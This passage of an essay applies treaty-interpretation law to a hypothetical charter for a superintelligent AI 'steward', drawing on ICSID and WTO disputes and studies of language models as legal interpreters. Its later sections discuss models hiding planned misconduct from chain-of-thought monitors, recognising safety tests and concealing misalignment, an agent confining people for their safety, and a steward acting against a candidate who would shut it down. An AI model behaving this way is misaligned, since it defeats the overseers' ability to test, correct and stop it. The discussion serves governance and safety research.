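The drafters can remove the presumption, since the Institute of International Law accepts that a treaty may provide otherwise. The charter could state that nobody may presume that the steward's acts are within its powers. It could also adopt the San Francisco statement in its original form, so that any reading the parties do not generally accept has no binding force. The parties would have to define "generally", perhaps as three quarters of them. They would also have to apply the test before the steward does anything it cannot undo, because voters would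 still remember the letters even if the steward's reading were later found to have no binding force.

### The danger of reading too narrowly

A cautious reading can also kill people. Suppose the steward detects an engineered virus in a city's water supply and can stop it only by closing the system at once. If the steward had to wait until 90 governments accepted that "such measures" includes closing waterworks, the charter would fail at its one purpose. The parties might also have let their own defences decay because they relied on the steward.

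The 1962 opinion contains the best legal argument for a generous reading. Opponents of the peacekeeping costs argued that the Security Council had to finance its operations through special agreements with members, but no such agreements existed. The International Court of Justice refused to conclude that the UN Charter had left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation". By the same logic, an interpreter should hesitate to find that the parties created an institution to protect them but denied it the means to do so.

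This argument is convincing for the waterworks, because closing them serves Article 1 directly, breaches no express limit and is easy to reverse. It is much weaker for the letters, because Article 2 prohibits them. The Security Council's opponents relied on a procedure that nobody had put into operation, not on a prohibition like this one.

The hardest case arises when every lawful measure has failed and only a forbidden one is left. WHO could leave the legality of nuclear weapons to the General Assembly, but there may be no other body that can do the steward's work. A strict reading of Article 2 could then lead to millions of deaths. But a reading that lets the limit lapse whenever the steward predicts disaster would leave no limit at all, because the parties cannot check that prediction.

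The parties could reduce this danger by writing an emergency power into the charter, so that the steward would not have to infer one. For example, the charter might let the steward take a measure that Article 2 would otherwise forbid if a small standing group of governments confirms that an emergency exists, the measure is reversible, and it ends after 72 hours unless the parties extend it. As in the Russian case, someone other than the actor would decide whether there was an emergency. Publishing the letters would still be unlawful, because nobody can reverse it. The parties would accept the risk that this rule might one day prevent the only measure that could save them.

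## What makes tribunals keep to the rules

The case against releasing the candidate's letters assumes that the Vienna rules can stop an interpreter who would prefer a different result. Some international lawyers doubt this because they think interpreters mostly reach their conclusions in other ways and then use the rules to justify them. If they are right, the charter's limits would depend less on its wording than on who interprets it and who can object.

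### The critics' argument

In *The Province of the Rules of Treaty Interpretation*, Bianchi and Zarbiyev start from the premise that the rules are too obvious to guide anyone. They quote the lawyer Joe Verhoeven, who called them "very banal" and could not imagine anyone setting out to read a treaty in bad faith while ignoring its words and aim.

Their next premise is that the elements of Article 31 can support conflicting interpretations. A reader who dislikes the ordinary meaning can appeal to the treaty's purpose, a special meaning, later practice or other international law, so some element will support almost any result.

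The third premise comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Repeating the instruction may not help, because the pupil may have understood it as "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". Whatever a person does, some reading of the rule fits it, and a second rule about how to apply the first has the same problem. People apply a rule in the same way because they share a practice.

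Bianchi and Zarbiyev conclude that an interpreter's assumptions and authority account for much of what lawyers attribute to the rules. They cite Golder's case, in which Judge Fitzmaurice wrote that the two sides were on "parallel tracks that never meet". One side began with the individual's rights and the other with what states had consented to. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case before the Court did, admitted that what people find in a text often depends on what they are looking for.

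Jan Klabbers thinks international lawyers have become "obsessed" with the Vienna rules and should pay more attention to the interpreter's character. Martti Koskenniemi argued in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989) that the method is circular, because a reader learns what the parties intended from their words but needs to know what they intended to tell which sense of the words counts.

### What the defenders claim

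Defenders of the rules concede much of this. Gardiner does not present the rules as a formula, but he holds that fixing which materials count limits the reasons an interpreter may give and allows others to contest them. The steward would have to defend releasing the letters by relying on the charter's words, context and purpose, or on something the parties had agreed, rather than by saying that most people would approve. Anyone with the same documents could check its argument.

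The two camps are closer than they sound, because Bianchi and Zarbiyev accept that treaty interpretation is "a constrained activity". They think the constraint comes from the shared conventions of the legal profession, not from the rules alone. This account is more convincing, but it raises a problem for the charter. Wittgenstein's pupil, told to keep adding two, writes 1,004 after 1,000. He is wrong because the rest of the class writes 1,002 and the teacher can correct him. A steward trained on the profession's writings might pick up its habits, but if nobody could correct it, it would lack the constraint that the teacher provides.

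### Counting the reasons tribunals give

If the defenders are right, tribunals should at least give their reasons in the form the rules prescribe. Fauchald (2008), in *The Legal Reasoning of ICSID Tribunals*, checked this in 98 ICSID decisions from 72 cases between 1998 and 2006. ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, hears claims by foreign investors against governments.

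Only 35 of the 98 decisions cited Articles 31 to 33, and only 20 actively used them. Most of the citations were only to Article 31(1). The share of decisions citing the articles rose from 21% in 1999–2002 to 47% in 2003–2006.

| Argument | Decisions using it, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Earlier ICSID decisions | 90 |
| Legal scholarship | 73 |
| Context | 49 |
| Object and purpose | 48 |
| Preparatory work | 25 |
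| Agreement between the treaty's parties | 6 |

The two most common arguments do not appear in Article 31. Few tribunals treated preparatory work as merely supplementary, and in seven decisions the tribunal started from it. Tribunals' use of it seemed to depend more on whether they could get it than on its rank in the Vienna rules.

These figures count only the reasons tribunals stated. A tribunal can apply a rule without citing it, and the earlier decisions it follows may have applied the rule carefully. The figures also cannot show why the arbitrators decided as they did. Schultz, in *Arbitral Decision-Making*, discusses studies that found no significant statistical evidence of factors outside the law, such as political bias, but this does not prove that the rules decided the cases.

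Newer studies also find that permanent courts apply the rules loosely. *The Interpretative Practice of the International Court of Justice* (2023) describes the Court's approach as flexible and dependent on context. *Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court* suggests, from a small sample, that the court's flexible use of the Vienna rules may conflict with its own founding treaty, which requires judges to construe crimes strictly. Flexible interpretation could conflict in the same way with a charter clause that denies the steward any doubtful power.

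### One treaty, one crisis, two answers

Argentina's economy collapsed at the end of 2001. In January 2002 the government ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and the gas companies' right to calculate tariffs in dollars. Two American investors in those companies, CMS and LG&E, brought separate ICSID claims under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Article XI of that treaty allowed measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect a state's essential security interests.

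In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded the company about $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted the plea and excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003.

Fauchald counts both tribunals' awards among the 20 decisions that made active use of the Vienna rules. The tribunals also agreed on much of what Article XI meant. Both thought that a severe economic crisis could fall under it, and that arbitrators could review whether Argentina's measures were necessary.

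The tribunals disagreed, among other things, about the role of customary law, which has its own defence of necessity. Under that defence, the state's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and the state must not have contributed substantially to the situation. The CMS tribunal in effect read these conditions into Article XI. The LG&E tribunal applied Article XI first and used customary law to support its conclusion.

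The two tribunals also judged the facts differently. The CMS tribunal thought the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that its own policies had contributed to the crisis. The LG&E tribunal thought the state's survival was at risk and that the government had to act across the whole economy. It expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not proved it.

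The Vienna rules help only with the disagreement about customary law. Article 31(3)(c) requires an interpreter to take account of other law, which is different from replacing the treaty's conditions with that law's. In 2007 an ICSID review committee found that the CMS tribunal had made a manifest error of law by conflating the two defences. But it left most of the award in place, because ICSID committees may annul awards only on narrow grounds.

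The rules did not produce one result, as the critics say, but they did expose a mistake, as the defenders say, which survived because nobody had the power to correct it. The arbitrators' personal outlooks do not fully explain the different results either. Albert Jan van den Berg sat on the LG&E tribunal, which accepted the plea, and a year later on one that rejected the same plea in a claim by Enron.

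Many disputes under the charter would also be about evidence. The Vienna rules do not specify how sure the steward must be that a candidate will start a war, or who has to prove it. The charter should therefore require the steward to prove that the danger exists and that no lawful alternative would work.

### What disciplines human interpreters

Judges on a bench have to persuade one another, and those who fail can publish a dissent for later courts and governments to use. ICSID arbitrators must state their reasons, and a committee may annul an award that gives none. Losing parties use this procedure often enough that BIICL and Baker Botts' *Annulment in ICSID Arbitration* examines more than 150 annulment decisions.

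Governments also have cruder ways to keep tribunals to the rules. They can decline to reappoint a judge or refuse to comply with a ruling. Argentina did not pay the CMS award for years, then settled it in 2013 along with several other awards. Governments can also withdraw from a treaty, as Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela did from the ICSID Convention between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador rejoined in 2021.

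These pressures do not always make interpretation more accurate. A judge who wants another term may favour the government that can block it, and a state may refuse to pay what a correct ruling requires because it is too expensive. But the pressures do remind interpreters that their authority depends on states continuing to accept it.

### How one country stopped the WTO's appeals

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms that governments could renew once. Three members heard each appeal. Governments appointed members by consensus, so a single objection could block an appointment.

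In 2016 the United States refused Seung Wha Chang of South Korea a second term on the WTO's Appellate Body because it objected to rulings he had joined. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which leaves the dispute unresolved because nobody can hear the appeal.

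The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) set out the complaints two months later in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). The report objected to "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva". It accused the Appellate Body of missing its 90-day deadline for appeals, letting its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, reviewing facts when it could review only law, and insisting that panels follow its earlier reports. It also objected to treating informal decisions by WTO members as subsequent agreements, as in the clove cigarettes case.

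One of the US Trade Representative's (USTR's) complaints about interpretation concerned rulings on "zeroing". Governments may charge extra duties on goods that a foreign company "dumps", or sells abroad for less than at home. When American officials calculated the average amount of dumping, they counted sales above the home price as zero dumping instead of letting them offset sales below it. This made the dumping look worse. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the anti-dumping agreement forbids this method. USTR replied that the agreement contains no such ban.

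That agreement tells panels to use the customary rules of interpretation. If those rules allow more than one reading, a panel must accept the importing government's choice among them. So the drafters expected the rules to leave some questions open, as the critics say they do. USTR complained that the Appellate Body had ignored the possibility of more than one permissible reading.

Others rejected all of the criticism. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), published on a trade law blog, called the report "sophomoric" and noted that the United States had lost more WTO cases than any other country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, defenders also pointed to vague treaty texts, a lack of resources and the inherent flexibility of treaty interpretation.

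The complaint about the deadline is sound, because the text allows no more than 90 days. The dispute over zeroing is much harder to settle. Fauchald found that WTO panels and the Appellate Body worked the Vienna rules into their reasoning to a significant degree, unlike ICSID tribunals. The Appellate Body lost the confidence of a major member even though it used the rules more carefully than many other tribunals did.

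The vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body remain unfilled. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling them for the 102nd time (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, recalling that it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Under an interim arrangement, arbitrators hear appeals between some members. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no reported movement on dispute settlement reform between December 2024 and September 2026. A General Council meeting in October 2026 also produced no decisions on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

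Obstruction gave the United States power over the interpreter, but it stopped sound rulings as well as disputed ones, and 132 governments could not override it. The United States also did not have to show that its own reading was correct.

### Could a party simply leave the charter?

Treaties often let a party withdraw after giving notice. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre. Withdrawal can be disputed even when a treaty has a withdrawal clause. For example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal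 from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Leaving the invented charter could make a state less safe. Article 2 protects only parties, so a state that left would lose its protection, but the steward could still act in that country to protect the remaining parties. The charter should keep Article 2 in force for states that leave and require the steward to end its operations on their territory.

### Which checks would survive

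Suppose the parties cannot replace the steward and cannot effectively disobey it.

| Check | Why it works on human interpreters | Against the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and dissents | Judges need votes on the bench. | None, if the steward decides alone. |
| Published reasons | Critics can find errors, and other judges can reject them. | Critics could still find errors, but could not make the steward correct them. |
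| Reappointment | Judges may want another term. | None, because the steward's term does not end. |
| Non-compliance | Courts rely on governments to carry out rulings. | None, where the steward can act by itself. |
| Obstruction | Institutions need staff, money and new members. | None, once the steward can run without them. |
| Withdrawal | Institutions lose members and authority. | A state could leave the treaty but might not escape the steward. |

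Publishing an interpreter's reasons would let governments spot a dangerous reading of the charter early. But criticism of those reasons constrains the interpreter only if someone else can act on it. This is the main argument for giving another body final authority over what the charter means.

### A tribunal for the charter

The parties could create a tribunal whose rulings bind the steward. Any party could bring a case, and if a set number of parties disputed a power, the steward would have to ask for a ruling before using it. For AI agents that follow treaties, *Treaty-Following AI* also considers special adjudicatory bodies as a complement to the Vienna rules.

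The judges would be useful even if they were worse lawyers than the steward, which might know every treaty case ever decided, because the steward would no longer judge its own powers. They should serve single terms, so that no government could punish them by refusing a second one. The charter should also include a way to fill vacancies, perhaps by drawing names from an agreed list. The peace treaties of the 1940s had no remedy when governments refused to appoint anyone, and the WTO had none when a member blocked every candidate.

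One objection is that a tribunal would be too slow. The right-to-strike opinion came two and a half years after the ILO decided to ask for it, while the steward might have only minutes to stop an attack. Courts can move faster in emergencies. The International Court of Justice issued its order in Walter LaGrand's case within about a day of Germany's request, but even that would sometimes be too late. The tribunal could settle foreseeable questions in advance, such as whether Article 3 ever permits the release of private letters. It could review the steward's urgent measures afterwards, provided they were all reversible.

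Powerful states might also capture the tribunal by controlling its budget or the list of judges. Capture by the steward would be harder to notice. The steward would hold much of the evidence and could probably argue its case better than any human lawyer. Judges who used AI tools for research might receive the steward's reasoning and mistake it for independent advice. The tribunal would need its own investigators, research tools built without the steward, and a ban on private contact with the steward. These precautions would reduce the danger, but nobody can be sure they would be enough against a superintelligent advocate.

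Even independent judges may depart from what the parties want, as the United States says the WTO's Appellate Body did. The parties could overrule them with a binding joint interpretation, but 120 governments would rarely agree on one. It would be safer if rulings that narrowed the steward's powers took effect at once, while those that widened them took effect only after several months, and not at all if enough parties objected.

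A government that disliked the tribunal might try to shut it down. When the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, governments that lost before panels could avoid a final ruling. If the charter worked the same way, stopping the tribunal would free the steward from supervision. The charter should instead make any disputed power lapse while the tribunal cannot sit. A hostile government could then weaken the steward by stopping the tribunal, so the narrow emergency power would have to remain available.

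The most serious objection is that the tribunal would depend on the steward to obey it. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand despite the Court's order, and a tribunal would be even less able to force a superintelligent system to comply. The steward would also have to interpret the tribunal's rulings. A specific order such as "do not publish these letters" leaves much less room for argument than "shall not interfere", but a steward that had decided to disobey could ignore either.

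The tribunal would therefore protect the parties from a steward's honest mistakes and overly broad readings of its powers only if the steward accepted correction. The parties would need good evidence that the steward would obey rulings against it before they gave it powers they could not take back.

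## Whether an AI system can apply the rules and be checked

Before the parties gave a steward powers they could not take back, they would need to know whether it reads treaties correctly and whether it acts on what it reads. They would need to check both, because an AI system, like a lawyer, can know the law and still break it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most existing tests measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and few measure whether the systems obey the law while doing other work, such as writing an advertisement. *Treaty-Following AI* gives a detailed plan for systems that would both interpret a treaty and obey it.

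### Agents that obey a state and a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi begin with a problem of trust between governments. If two states agree that their AI agents will not attack each other's power grids, neither can verify this without inspecting the other's secret networks. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might also attack on its own initiative if it thought this would help. The victim could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack and might assume that the government had, so even an honest government would struggle to make a believable promise.

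One proposed solution is for each state to deploy only agents that refuse to breach a named treaty, even when their own government orders them to. The treaty could look like any other, and would legally bind only the states, not the agents. Designers would build the agents to check their plans against the treaty's text, much as AI companies already train models to follow a constitution or specification.

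In the simplest version, the check takes place in the agent's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Suppose a ministry tells its agent to break into the computers that run a neighbouring state's power grid and map them, and the treaty forbids "attacks" on power networks. The agent notices that the order might breach the treaty, finds the clause and sets out the plausible readings. An "attack" might be any intrusion, or only one that causes damage. If the text does not settle the point, the agent may consult other international law and any rulings by the treaty's own arbitral body, and then rank the readings. It then estimates how likely the order is to be a breach, compares this with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept, and either refuses or carries on.

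If the accepted risk of a breach is 5%, an agent that acts a thousand times at that limit will break the treaty about fifty times, even if its estimates are accurate. Maas and Olasunkanmi also expect that a full check before every act might take too much computing power. They suggest that agents could reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or rely on legal intuition to decide which acts need a closer look. That intuition would then settle many of the legal questions without leaving any reasoning that people could read.

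### Two ways to instruct the reader

The agents could simply apply the Vienna rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi observe that the Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not expressly exclude an AI system. Many of the difficulties they foresee are practical. Drafting records are scattered, and those of nearly all Council of Europe treaties are closed. Article 31(3)(c), on other relevant rules of international law, could also make an agent search a huge body of law before every act. They suggest that the agent could consult one outside regime at a time, perhaps chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. That would save time, but the result could depend on which regime the agent consulted first, which is hard to reconcile with treating interpretation as a "single combined operation".

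Alternatively, states could write their own rules of interpretation into the treaty. They could define terms that have no settled public meaning, such as "self-replication", and set up an arbitral body whose rulings the agents must follow. The body could also decide hypothetical cases, so that agents have rulings to rely on before a real incident. Maas and Olasunkanmi base this option partly on Article 31(4), but that paragraph covers the special meaning of a term, not a special method of interpretation. Their stronger argument is that the Vienna rules are defaults, so states may agree on different ones.

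They also suggest that the parties could treat the conduct of other treaty-following agents as practice under the treaty, to keep the agents' readings consistent. Agreement between agents serving rival governments is some evidence that a reading does not favour one side, and a single steward could not provide that evidence.

### The best reading and a defensible one

A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's lawyer looks for a favourable reading that is still defensible. In the grid case, the best reading might be that breaking in is already an attack, but a lawyer could defend the view that an attack requires damage. Because states would want their own agents to give some weight to national interests, Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that two states' agents might behave differently under the same words. They think governments might tolerate small differences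 in order to reach an agreement.

Such differences are tolerable because each government has agents and lawyers to press the opposite case, but the steward would have no opponent of equal skill. If it chose a merely defensible reading in its own favour, 120 foreign ministries might be unable to refute it. The charter should therefore require the steward to adopt the best reading, even when a more convenient one is arguable.

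The two arrangements also differ in who answers for mistakes. Maas and Olasunkanmi want a treaty-following agent's acts to count in law as acts of the state that deploys it. They rely on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), which cover conduct under a state's "effective control". They argue that even an agent that might ignore orders is under such control, because the state supplies its computing power and can stop it at any moment. A steward that served all the parties and could run without any of them would not fit this description, so the charter would have to specify which states must pay for the damage if the steward breaks the charter's terms.

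Maas and Olasunkanmi also warn that a clever agent might argue that a treaty does not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state. The steward could make the same argument, since it is not a party to the charter. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the charter's limits apply to the steward's conduct whatever its legal status.

### Reading the rules or locking the door

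Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue against having an agent police itself by reasoning about a treaty. They argue that a language model predicts text rather than weighing legal risk as a judge does, so its designers can only hope that it produces a refusal. They call the method "merely advanced prompt engineering" and prefer fixed controls on what an agent can reach. For example, an agent without access to a power grid's computers cannot attack them, however it interprets the treaty.

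The charter should use such controls wherever the parties can name the forbidden act in advance, for example by keeping the steward out of voting machines. But no access permission can express "shall not interfere in the political life of any Party". The steward needs a channel for public warnings about failing dams and epidemics, and it could publish the candidate's letters through the same channel. To block the letters and let the warnings through, someone or something has to read both the message and the charter.

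The point about predicting text is less persuasive because it describes how a model produces an answer, not how good the answer is. Maas and Olasunkanmi also concede that today's agents are probably too brittle for their plan, and they don't claim that the chain-of-thought check is the most robust way to carry it out. But Osmond and Jego are right that a reader who is correct 99 times in 100 is a poor substitute for a lock when a lock would work.

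### One question in nine wordings

In a recent American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". He asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning, reasoning that they can predict how ordinary people use words because they are trained on such varied text.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 short insurance disputes that 1,338 American English speakers had judged in an earlier study. In one of them, a car policy covers "accessories", and the reader must decide whether a damaged navigation device is one. The researchers asked GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about every dispute, wording the question in nine ways. Some wordings asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was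 not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right, with the options in either order.

A reader who understood the policy would give equivalent answers to all nine, but the models often did not. Slight changes in format could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers matched people's judgments moderately at best, and some did so only in certain wordings. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a dispute could exploit this by choosing the wording that favours its side.

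These models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026. The researchers also measured only the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. Laypeople are also not quite the right standard for a treaty, whose ordinary meaning depends on context and on how informed readers use its terms. We can therefore infer little from the results about how often a steward would go wrong, but the method would be a good way to test one. If the steward's view of "interfere" changed when someone asked "is this forbidden?" instead of "is this allowed?", the parties could not rely on it.

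The parties would also have to run this test in every authentic language. With six languages, each question would have 54 versions. The insurance disputes were all in English, so they do not test the comparison of texts that Article 33 requires. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open whether several authentic texts would make agents' interpretations less consistent, because each agent might rely on a different version, or more consistent, because one version can clarify another.

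### Models as judges

In an experiment, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this, which pointed to an acquittal, and the others received one that did not. The researchers also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal. His character was legally irrelevant, yet on average the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to the precedent.

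In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had in another run of the experiment. Tests on many other models largely confirmed the result. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, because lawyers disagree about whether a judge should depart from the law to avoid an unjust result.

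The parties would probably prefer the model's approach for the limits in Article 2. They would not want the ban on interference to weaken because a candidate was hateful. But the case had one main issue, and the model was given all the papers. An interpreter of the charter would have to decide which materials matter and what to do when they conflict.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT 5.4 on 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with human annotators and other models assessing the quality of its reasoning. Assessing the reasoning is closer to what the charter would need, because a correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an earlier experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave the briefs average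 to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, and praised their clarity and organisation, but found the legal analysis weak.

### Measuring disagreement

In a study of how far models disagree about what a rule requires, He and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When the model learned of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, it decided to shut the doors and keep a couple inside for their own safety. Article 1 of the invented charter, which tells the steward to "prevent" catastrophic harm, could lead to the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale.

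The experiments used rules based on 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. The 5,000 test cases came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Five open models judged whether the conversations complied with a rule: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama3.3-70B, Gemma2-27B and Gemma3-27B.

The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly. If *p* is the share of judges who give a particular answer, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the answers. Suppose four of five judges say that a reply complies and one says that it does not. The entropy is then (0.8 × 0.32) + (0.2 × 2.32), or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for yes-or-no questions.

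In a first run on 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 56 rules produced at least one dissent in more than half the cases. The rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" did so in over 85%. The researchers then told the panel to interpret the five most disputed rules using one of twelve methods at a time. Two were a narrow reading that kept to the text and a broad one guided by purpose, and the other ten came from more specific maxims that lawyers use to interpret statutes. Disagreement on all five rules was at or near its highest when the panel was given no method. Many methods reduced disagreement on some of the rules, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

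This modestly supports giving a steward a prescribed method. However, the twelve methods did not include the Vienna rules, which might reduce disagreement less because they leave more to judgment than a single maxim does.

### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules themselves. Qwen2.5-32B judged each conversation under all twelve methods, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then reworded the rule to bring the twelve verdicts closer together. In one version, the smaller model proposed ten rewordings per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. These are the best rewordings of the five rules they studied, with the average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations.

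| Original rule | Reworded rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
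| "respect" privacy, family and property rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for each of these rewordings most saw no substantial change in meaning. A treaty lawyer would object to the third row, where a duty to oppose torture became a ban on condoning it. A chatbot's reply about baking bread satisfies the new rule because it doesn't condone torture, but it satisfies the old one only if "oppose" is read loosely. The judges may therefore have agreed more because the new rule requires less.

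The same procedure might turn "The Steward shall prevent catastrophic harm" into "The Steward shall not cause catastrophic harm". Interpreters would disagree less, but the parties would lose the protection they created the steward to provide. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still expresses what its makers intended.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a reading is correct. Two of the five judges on the panel were Qwen models and two were Gemma models, so a mistake common to one developer's models could take two votes. Without instructions on how to interpret, all five leaned towards broad readings, and for the rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity", broad readings dominated entirely. A similar panel might unanimously read Article 1 of the charter as granting a sweeping power. The entropy would be zero, but the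 agreement might only reflect a habit the models had picked up from similar training. In the right-to-strike case, the regional courts that confirmed the right had drawn on the ILO's own bodies, so their agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed.

Disagreement between models would be more useful to the drafters. Before signing, they could give a draft charter to many models and look for clauses the models interpret differently. Human negotiators would then decide what those clauses should mean. If they let a model choose the wording with the lowest entropy, they might sign a clear text that none of them wanted.

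### Stated reasons and real ones

Lawyers usually check an interpreter by reading the reasons given for a decision. Kolt and colleagues note that this partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials in real time, and they suggest that AI systems should also have to give legally valid justifications. But they warn that monitoring a model's chain of thought often doesn't reliably show why the model gave its answer.

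Maas and Olasunkanmi describe how Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law. The models correctly explained that a lawyer identifies a customary rule by looking at what states do and what they accept as law, and they gave plausible answers to particular questions. Deeks and Hollis then pressed the models on how they had reached those answers and found that they had not used that method. The models had searched the literature generally and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups. A steward could make the same mistake with Article 31 by justifying its answer in terms of context and purpose after reaching it in some other way.

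Training can make this worse. Models that learn from human approval may become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. In some experiments, when researchers penalised a model for planning misconduct in its chain of thought, it learned to leave the plan out and misbehave anyway.

One hopeful argument is that a model may need its written reasoning to solve a hard problem with many steps, so a false step would make it fail. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that this helps in law. A false step in a mathematical proof usually ruins the proof, but a dubious premise in a legal argument can make the desired conclusion easier to reach.

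Written reasoning may also become a worse guide as models improve. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which reasoning models gave less faithful accounts of their reasoning on many tasks as they became larger and more capable. They also describe work on "continuous thought" models, which reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Such a model leaves no readable chain of thought to monitor. If the steward worked this way, inspectors would have only the reasons it published.

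American administrative law offers a partial remedy. Kolt and colleagues point out that, under that law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave. The charter could likewise allow the steward to do only what its published reasons support, so an act with bad published reasons would be unlawful whatever the steward's real reasons were. But this works only if readers can recognise bad reasons, and Maas and Olasunkanmi fear that a sufficiently skilled system could write legal arguments whose flaws nobody would detect. False reasons also do not help readers predict what the steward will do next.

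### Are human judges easier to read?

Defenders of AI interpreters can reply that nobody can see into a judge's mind either. The defendant's character influenced the 31 American judges, though few judges would write in an opinion that they had acquitted a general because he seemed sorry. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that we evaluate judges partly by whether they decide similar cases alike and resist improper influences. States could test AI agents the same way until all the parties accepted their readings, even if nobody knew how the agents reached them.

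Maas and Olasunkanmi also give the main objection. People have some reason to assume that a judge understands words such as "harm" and "political life" much as the drafters did, because both have human minds. A judge who has decided a hundred ordinary cases sensibly is therefore unlikely to do something bizarre in the next. An AI system might match human readings in every test and still have a different concept of harm, which would show only in an untested situation.

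Whether tested consistency is enough depends on what the system can do. It may be enough for an agent that checks customs forms and that its government can switch off. It seems less likely to be enough for a steward. If a steward made no errors in 10,000 independent test cases, the parties could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At close to that rate, a steward that interpreted the charter 5,000 times a day could still make one or two errors every day.

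Even this calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the real work and the steward behaves the same way in both. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were undergoing safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment. A steward that wanted more power would have good reason to interpret the charter modestly until it had passed the tests.

Good tests would still catch many faults. The war-crimes experiment suggests one that does not rely on the steward's explanations. The examiners would change a fact that should make no legal difference and see whether the decision changes. They could give the steward the case of the candidate's letters twice, with the same evidence of a coming war. In one version, the candidate has promised to shut the steward down, and in the other, the candidate has promised to extend its powers. If the steward would publish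 the letters only in the first version, its stated concern for peace is not the whole reason.

The parties would also have to check that the steward in operation was the one they had tested. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest verifying that nobody has altered an approved model, and comparing random samples of its legal judgments with those of a separate, certified AI agent. Inspectors could monitor data centres' electricity use for signs of heavy computation that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. A new version could interpret the charter differently, so it should pass the tests before it replaces the old one, which should have no part in setting or marking them.
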